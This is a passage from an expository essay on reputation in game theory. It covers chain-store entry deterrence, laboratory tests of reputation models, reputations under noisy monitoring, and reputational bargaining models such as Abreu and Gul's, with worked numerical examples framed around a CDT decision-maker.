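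The Levine and Fudenberg argument implies that the machine is worth at most 18 in any equilibrium, however many towns there are. A monopolist that fights everyone loses 3 whenever an entrant comes in, compared with keeping that entrant out, and this happens at most six times. But a fixed loss matters more to an impatient agent. If the series has no end and the monopolist discounts each town's profit by 1% relative to the one before, fighting everyone guarantees it a weighted average of 1.82 per town, compared with 2 from the machine. If it discounts by 10%, the guarantee is only 0.59.

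A cheaper purchase might raise the entrants' estimate without binding the monopolist. Kreps and Wilson suggest that a firm facing repeated entry need only make fighting possible, for example by building spare capacity, and perhaps make it look more likely to be profitable. Raising the estimate from 1% to 2% this way would keep out one more entrant, which is worth 2 to the monopolist. But by Bayes' rule, building the capacity is no evidence of toughness if every ordinary monopolist would build it.

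### Laboratory tests

In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, Camerer and Weigelt (1988) had people play an eight-period lending game. In each period, a lender decides whether to lend, and the borrower then repays or keeps the money. Most borrowers earned more in a single period by keeping it, but there was a small, known chance that a borrower earned more by repaying. In theory, ordinary borrowers should repay in the early periods and default more and more often towards the end. After playing the game many times, borrowers did roughly this, but they repaid more often and for longer than predicted. Camerer and Weigelt could account for the difference by supposing that lenders already believed, before the experiment, that there was an additional 17% chance that a borrower preferred to repay.

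Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, cast doubt on that explanation. Using the same payoffs as Camerer and Weigelt, they got much the same results. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour changed systematically, but in a direction the theory did not predict. No additional belief of the kind Camerer and Weigelt proposed could explain this, and the size of the belief estimated from Ochs and Neral's data didn't match the earlier figure.

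*On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* (Jung, Kagel and Levin, 1994) reports a chain-store experiment with eight entrants. Ordinary monopolists often fought the early entrants, even when the experimenters had not created any tough monopolists. This could mean that players had their own doubts about whether a monopolist was ordinary, but the data also contradicted several of Kreps and Wilson's predictions.

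Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, had subjects at Princeton play a game with either four or eight entrants. In theory, the number of entrants should matter a great deal. Each defender had a one-third chance of being a committed type. An ordinary defender got 300 points if the entrant stayed out, 160 for giving way and 70 for fighting. Fighting therefore earned 90 points less than giving way, while each later entrant who stayed out earned the defender 140 more.

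With eight entrants, none of the first three should have come in, and ordinary defenders should have fought any that did. With four, about 36% of first entrants should have come in. In fact, more than 80% did, as did the great majority in the eight-entrant game. Most ordinary defenders gave way to the first entrant in both games, and they were more likely to do so in the longer game, where a reputation should have been worth more. Even after four repetitions of the eight-entrant game, about half still gave way at the start. Those who had not yet given way kept fighting until the second-to-last entrant, well after fighting had stopped being worthwhile.

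Reputations still influenced entrants, who came in significantly more often against defenders who had given way before. From about the third entrant on, many stayed out if the defender had never given way. When Tingley and Walter ran the game with a single entrant, ordinary defenders chose to fight only 8% of the time, so few of them seem to have enjoyed fighting for its own sake. Many of the errors came from the same people. Some defenders gave way every time, and one advised future players to pick whatever gave 160 points.

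A CDT agent should therefore expect to give up some payoff to build its reputation. In the equilibrium, the early entrants stay out, but in the laboratory they entered to see what would happen. With these payoffs, the defender loses 180 points by fighting the first two entrants and recovers them if it keeps out two later entrants who would otherwise have entered. Rosenthal had proposed treating such games as one-person decision problems, in which each player assigns its own probabilities to what others will do later. That approach suits CDT well, and the experiments provide better evidence for those probabilities than the equilibrium does.

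### When others see only the results

In the chain-store game everyone sees whether the monopolist fought. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2002), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, show that reputations eventually disappear when others see conduct only through unreliable signals. In their example, a long-lived player meets a series of opponents. If we cast them as a firm and its customers, the payoffs, with the firm's first, are:

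| | Customer buys premium | Customer buys basic |
|---|---|---|
| Firm does good work | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Firm does shoddy work | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A customer buys premium if good work is more likely than not. Shoddy work always earns the firm 1 more on the current sale, so an uncommitted firm does good work only to protect its reputation.

If customers can see the quality of the work, a reputation can last forever. One lapse would prove that the firm is uncommitted, and every later customer would buy basic. The firm would gain 1 from the lapse and lose 1 on each later sale. Kreps and Wilson similarly remark that a reputation seems to be more powerful the more fragile it is.

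Now suppose customers learn only whether the product broke. 10% of products break after good work and 40% after shoddy work, and customers expect an uncommitted firm to always do shoddy work. A breakdown then divides the odds that the firm is committed by four. If customers are 99.9% sure that the firm is committed, one breakdown lowers their estimate only to 99.6%, and the next customer still buys premium. The firm can therefore gain 1 from a shoddy job and lose almost nothing.

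The same is true of the next job, and the firm keeps yielding until the lapses add up. If it always does shoddy work, the estimate typically falls from 99.9% to below one half after about 22 sales. The decline is slower if customers expect better of an uncommitted firm, because a breakdown is then weaker evidence. But Cripps and colleagues prove that the decline is practically certain in the end, unless the firm would have reason to do what it is known for even if everyone knew its type.

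This doesn't contradict the earlier bound, which also holds with unreliable signals. A patient firm's average profit, calculated from the beginning, is still close to what commitment would give it, because most of its discounted profit comes before it loses its reputation. A commitment device becomes more valuable after that loss. Once customers have switched to the basic product, a visible guarantee that made shoddy work unprofitable would raise the firm's profit from 1 to 2 per sale.

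Old firms do sometimes have good reputations, so something must renew the doubt about what type they are. Cripps and colleagues suggest that types may change, for example when a business gets a new owner. If there is a probability ρ of this before each sale, and a new owner is committed with probability p₀, customers should replace their estimate p with

(1 − ρ)p + ρp₀

With ρ at 1% and p₀ at 0.2, the estimate is at most 99.2% when a sale begins, and a breakdown then lowers it to about 97%. Customers who allow for such changes give more weight to recent conduct, and the firm always has something to lose. Wolitzky reports that even a very small chance of change restores the long-run value of a reputation.

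Forgetting has a similar effect, but it is worse for customers. In a model by Liu and Skrzypacz that Wolitzky describes, customers see only the firm's most recent sales. Their trust grows gradually after each lapse, and whenever the visible record shows no lapses, an uncommitted firm exploits its customers and then starts rebuilding their trust.

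## Bargaining with someone who may be unable to give way

The entrants had only the monopolist's reputation to judge, but in a negotiation each side may wonder whether the other's demand is a bluff while hoping that its own will be believed. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) model this with two players who must divide a sum of 1 and whose demands add up to more than that. Each player may be a committed type, who insists on its demand forever, or an uncommitted type, who can give in at any moment and accept what the other's demand leaves. Neither can see which type the other is, and both value a share less the later they receive it.

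Suppose A and B each demand 0.6, so whoever gives in gets 0.4. Both discount the future at a rate of 0.1 a month, so a share loses about 10% of its value with each month of delay. At the outset, there is a 10% probability that A is committed and a 1% probability that B is.

### How fast each side gives way

If an uncommitted A holds out instead of taking 0.4 now, it loses 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 a month to delay but gains 0.2 if B gives in first. If B gives in at a rate of λ a month, A's expected gain from waiting is 0.2λ a month, which equals the loss when λ is 0.2. Abreu and Gul show that in equilibrium, after the first moment, each player gives in at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between giving in and waiting.

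More generally, let a and b be the two demands and r the rate at which A discounts the future. B's concession rate is then

λ = r(1 − b) / (a + b − 1)

The numerator is what A loses per month by not accepting B's terms, and the denominator is what A gains if B accepts A's terms. B's rate therefore depends on A's impatience rather than B's.

A CDT agent can make the same comparison using its own estimate of how likely its opponent is to yield. With these demands, it should hold out a little longer if it thinks the opponent is giving in at a rate above 0.2 a month. If it never expects the rate to rise above that, it should yield. The rate must account for the chance that the opponent can't yield. If A is 50% sure that B is committed, waiting is worthwhile only if an uncommitted B would be giving in at a rate above 0.4 a month.

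### Why both reputations reach certainty together

Only uncommitted players give in, so a player who keeps holding out looks more and more committed. If a player's initial reputation is z and it gives in at a constant rate λ, Bayes' rule makes its reputation after t months

z · e^(λt)

At a rate of 0.2, reputations double about every three and a half months. A would reach certainty after 11.5 months if it started from 10%, and B would take 23 months from 1%.

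Neither side's reputation for being committed can reach certainty before the other's. Suppose everyone became certain that A was committed while B might still be bluffing. An uncommitted B would then have nothing to wait for and would give in immediately. Just before then, an uncommitted A would rather wait for B to give in than give in itself. It would therefore have stopped giving in earlier, so A's reputation would have stopped growing before it reached certainty.

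B therefore has to make up the difference at the start. It gives in immediately with probability 0.9, so that if it doesn't, its reputation jumps to 0.01/0.1 = 10%, the same as A's. The 0.9 averages over an uncommitted B, which gives in at once about 91% of the time, and a committed B, which never does. A doesn't give in at the first moment, because if both players might do so, each would prefer to wait an instant and see whether the other had.

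| Time | A's reputation | B's reputation | Chance that there is no deal yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone can yield | 10% | 1% | 100% |
| Just after the start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 months | 27% | 27% | 1.4% |
| 10 months | 74% | 74% | 0.2% |
| 11.5 months | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |

After 11.5 months, only committed players are left, and they never agree. An uncommitted A expects 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. An uncommitted B expects 0.40, since giving in at once is one of its best options and yields that amount.

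These shares add up to 0.98, so two uncommitted players lose little to delay here. They would lose far more if they were evenly matched. If both had a reputation of 1%, neither would give in at the start, and each would expect 0.40. Delay would then waste a fifth of the sum, even though the chance that both really were committed would be only one in 10,000.

### What silence proves

A's silence at the first moment is no evidence that A is committed, because an uncommitted A would have stayed silent too. But B's silence multiplies the odds that B is committed by eleven, from 1:99 to 1:9, because an uncommitted B would have held out only one time in eleven. Someone who expects a quick surrender and doesn't get one should therefore sharply raise their estimate of the chance that the other side is committed.

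After that, each further month of silence raises both reputations by about 22%. The increase is smaller when the demands are greedier. If both players demanded 0.9, each would gain 0.8 if the other gave in, and would be delaying a share of only 0.1 by waiting. The rate of giving in would fall to 0.0125 a month, and a month's silence would raise a reputation by little more than 1%. Starting from 10%, each player would need about 15 years to convince the other. An uncommitted player has little to lose by rejecting a terrible offer, so the rejection is weak evidence about whether the player could have accepted.

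### The value of seeming a little more stubborn

When both demands are fixed at 0.6, the player with the stronger reputation expects 0.6 − 0.2w/s, where w is the weaker reputation and s the stronger one. The other player expects 0.4. If B could raise its reputation from 1% to 5%, its chance of yielding at once would fall from 90% to 50%. A's expected share would fall from 0.58 to 0.50, but B's would stay at 0.40. B would benefit only if its reputation exceeded A's 10%. At 20%, for example, B would expect 0.50.

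When two players are equally likely to be committed, a small increase in one player's probability of being committed can raise that player's expected share considerably. If each is committed with a probability of one in a thousand, each expects a share of 0.40. If one player's probability rose to two in a thousand, that player's expected share would rise to 0.50, because the other player would yield immediately half the time.

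Here too, looking committed is better than being committed. If A never yields, an uncommitted B can still take 0.4, whereas a committed B gets nothing. With the original reputations, being unable to yield lowers B's expected share from 0.40 to about 0.387, and A's from 0.58 to about 0.579. This loss from keeping a commitment is the k in the inequality (q₁ − q₀) · V > c + k. A CDT agent in B's position would therefore pay for a visible device only if it raised B's reputation well above A's.

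### Choosing what to demand

The demands have been fixed so far, but Abreu and Gul also let each player choose one from a range. The players know that for every demand in the range, there are committed types who insist on it. A modest demand then gives a player an advantage, because the opponent has been offered more and so loses more by waiting. To keep the opponent indifferent between waiting and giving in, a player who asks for less has to give in at a faster rate, so its reputation grows faster while it holds out.

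This matters most when commitment is very unlikely. Suppose each player has a one-in-a-million probability of being committed, and A demands 0.6 while B demands 0.5. A concedes at a rate of 0.4 a month and B at 0.5, so B's reputation for being committed would reach certainty first. A therefore has to yield at once with a probability of about 94%. Even if A were ten times as likely as B to be committed, it would have to yield at once about 37% of the time. As the probabilities shrink further, the difference in how fast the reputations grow outweighs any fixed ratio between their initial levels.

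Abreu and Gul prove that delay disappears as the probability that each player is committed approaches zero, provided that the two probabilities fall at similar rates and that every demand has some types committed to it. The players then divide the sum in inverse proportion to their discount rates. If A discounts at 5% a month and B at 10%, A gets two-thirds. In the models where both players attempt to commit simultaneously, by contrast, both could end up demanding the whole sum.

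Abreu and Gul argue that letting the players haggle, as real negotiators do, instead of only holding out or giving in completely, makes almost no difference if both sides can make offers often enough. Suppose B proposes a compromise, revealing that it isn't committed, while A may still be. B has reason to keep refusing A's terms only if it expects A to soften soon, and like the entrants who kept seeing price wars, it can be wrong about this only a limited number of times. When offers are frequent, the bargaining ends almost immediately, and B gets about what it would have got by accepting A's terms at the start. The argument extends a result by the economist Roger Myerson about bargaining in which only one side might be committed.

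### Kambe's variant

People don't usually enter a negotiation attached to an exact figure. In *Bargaining with Imperfect Commitment* (Kambe 1994), both players start uncommitted and make whatever demands they like. Each may then become committed to its demand, and the other can't see whether this has happened. Because the demand comes first, it carries no information about who will be committed.

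Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, a survey of the field, explain that the players make demands that are just compatible and would produce a tie in the race to certainty. A player who asked for more would lose the race and end up with no more than the other had left for it. A player who asked for less would simply get less. With equal discount rates and probabilities z₁ and z₂ of becoming committed, the first player's share is

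ln z₂ / (ln z₁ + ln z₂)

If A becomes committed 10% of the time, the two models give these expected shares to uncommitted players:

| Chance that B is committed | Both demand 0.6: A, B | Kambe's variant: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.58, 0.40 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| 5% | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.57, 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.40, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.59 |

In Kambe's variant, the players agree immediately, so nothing is wasted. B also benefits from every increase in its chance of becoming committed, even while it remains the weaker player. When demands are fixed at 0.6, the first increases hurt A without helping B. Whether a CDT agent should give something up for a slightly better reputation therefore depends on whether the two sides can still adjust their demands.

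When commitment is rare, however, a small difference in the players' probabilities of commitment is less valuable in Kambe's variant. If one player becomes committed one time in a thousand and the other two times in a thousand, the second gets only about 0.53.

### Knowing little about the other side

These calculations require each player to know how likely the other is to be committed, what the other believes, and that both are playing the equilibrium. In *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, Wolitzky (2012) asks what a bargainer can secure without this knowledge. The bargainer announces a plan of demands, which may change over time, and becomes committed to it with probability at least ε. She knows only that her opponent will respond optimally given his beliefs, and that he assigns probability at least ε to her following the plan.

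The largest share that she can guarantee herself is

1 / (1 − ln ε)

The share she can secure is about 30% if ε is one in ten, 13% if it is one in a thousand, and 7% if it is one in a million. She should demand this share at the start, then raise the demand to compensate herself for any delay. With ε at one in ten and a discount rate of 0.1 a month, she would ask for 30% at first, 50% after five months and everything after twelve. Wolitzky points out that unions sometimes demand pay for the days they spent on strike, and that in most American states defendants owe interest on damages for the period before judgment.

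The formula comes from the worst beliefs that the opponent could hold. Let u be the guaranteed share and r the discount rate, so that her demand after t months is ue^(rt). Suppose he thinks that, if she isn't committed, she may at any moment give up and let him have everything. Delay costs him r a month in total, partly in lost interest and partly because her demand is rising. He gains ue^(rt) if she gives up. He therefore keeps waiting only if he thinks she is giving up at a rate of at least

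r / (ue^(rt))

This adds up to 1/u − 1 by the time her demand reaches 1. But if she never gives up, he can keep expecting her to give up only until the total reaches −ln ε, when he becomes certain that she is committed. Setting the two totals equal gives u = 1/(1 − ln ε).

If her demand rose more slowly, he could delay accepting and leave her with less than the guaranteed share. If it rose faster, it would reach 1 before he was convinced, and they might never agree. The same plan works when both sides may become committed, and it guarantees her almost as much if her opponent is unlikely to become committed.

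The guaranteed minimum can be well below what an agent should expect. In the original example, A expects 0.58 in equilibrium but could guarantee itself only about 0.30 by this method, or slightly less because B might be committed. A CDT agent should therefore adopt the cautious plan only if it can't find one that it expects to do better.

### The Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer experiment

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2014), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's game in the laboratory. Two players made their initial demands simultaneously. If the demands were incompatible, they stayed fixed while a clock ran and each player decided when to concede. In some sessions, subjects did not know whether their opponent was another subject or a computer that always insisted on a particular share. In a control treatment, every opponent was another subject.

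Subjects made the computer's demand more often when they could pass for the computer. This supports the central idea of the theory, since imitating a stubborn machine is pointless if everyone knows there isn't one. But many subjects still asked for an equal split, and agreements took longer than Abreu and Gul's model predicts. The extra delay would be hard to explain by subjects suspecting one another of being stubborn too, because in the model the rate at which players give in after the first moment depends on their demands and impatience, not on how likely they are to be committed.

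Embrey and colleagues also found subjects whose first demand already gave way to the computer's. An evolutionary model by Abreu and Sethi, which Fanning and Wolitzky describe, implies that such people should exist. A stable population that contains types who insist on a share α must also contain types who ask for only 1 − α. Without these less demanding types, even greedier ones could do better and spread. Stubborn types survive in this model because it deducts a penalty from flexible players' payoffs for their more sophisticated behaviour.

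An older experiment by Roth and Malouf suggests that stubborn demands come from ideas of fairness. Pairs of subjects bargained over how to divide the chances of winning a prize. When the prize was worth three times as much to one player as to the other, agreements clustered around equal chances and around a 75% chance for the player with the smaller prize, which made the players' expected winnings equal. When the prizes were the same, subjects always agreed on equal chances. Both clusters fit an idea of fairness, so people may find it easiest to believe that someone is stuck on a demand that looks fair.

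### Which stubborn types are possible

The predictions depend on what kinds of stubbornness the players think they might meet. Abreu and Gul mention, for example, a type who demands a share but would accept anything above 80% of it. An opponent could then do better by offering a little over 80% than by giving in completely, and who can make offers and when would matter again.

Other types may claim that they will never yield, hold out for a long time, and then accept anything. Suppose that after five months the only opponents who would still be holding out are committed types and people who will give up one month later, and that the second kind is five times as common. With demands of 0.6, giving in now is worth 0.4. Waiting one more month and then giving in if necessary is worth about

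0.905 × (5/6 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 0.4) = 0.51

so it is better to wait. Fanning and Wolitzky report that when such pretenders are common enough, even the claim to be the type that would otherwise do best stops working, because opponents hold out in the hope that it is false.

A player's alternatives to a deal also matter. Suppose each player could walk away and get 0.45 elsewhere, which is more than the 0.4 a committed opponent would offer but less than an even split. Bluffing then achieves nothing, because an opponent who believed the bluff would walk away. Compte and Jehiel showed that in such cases the players stop pretending to be committed and immediately agree on the terms they would have reached if neither could have been committed. This result is weaker when more modest committed types are possible, because their offers may be better than walking away. When other researchers added outside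 options to the laboratory game, subjects imitated aggressive computers less, but they also walked away too often, so they wasted as much overall as before.

Deadlines also change the division. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning 2016) models negotiations that have to end by a date nobody knows exactly. Many deals come at the very start or shortly before the deadline, and few in between. Roth and Malouf's subjects also tended to agree late. If committed types insist on fixed shares and are very rare, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution, however impatient each player is. Two players who each care only about their own amount of money would then split it equally, even if one discounted at 5% and the other at 10%. Without a deadline, the more patient one would get two-thirds. If committed types can change their demands over time, the outcome approaches what the players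 would get by taking turns to make offers with no committed types.

The prediction that delay vanishes when commitment is rare also fails in some cases, such as when both sides expect news. In a later model by Fanning, an event such as an election will change how much delay harms each side. Both make aggressive demands and wait for the event, each hoping that the other will turn out to have more to lose. A compromise would help both, but proposing one gives the opponent even more to gain by waiting.

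Fanning also studied whether a mediator could reduce the delay when both parties bluff. The mediator privately asks each side whether it would accept a compromise, and announces the compromise only if both say yes. This helps only if the mediator sometimes stays silent even when both sides have accepted. When the players are equally matched, the best such scheme improves on unaided bargaining if they dislike risk or if the share that committed types demand is larger than the probability of meeting one.

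Most of these models assume that committed types exist, but Basak gives them ordinary motives. Each party has a private minimum, below which it prefers no deal. Parties with a high minimum always insist on it, while those with a low one imitate them for a while and then give in, as in Abreu and Gul's game. A party with a high minimum, like someone too proud to pay a blackmailer, can therefore follow CDT and still never give way.
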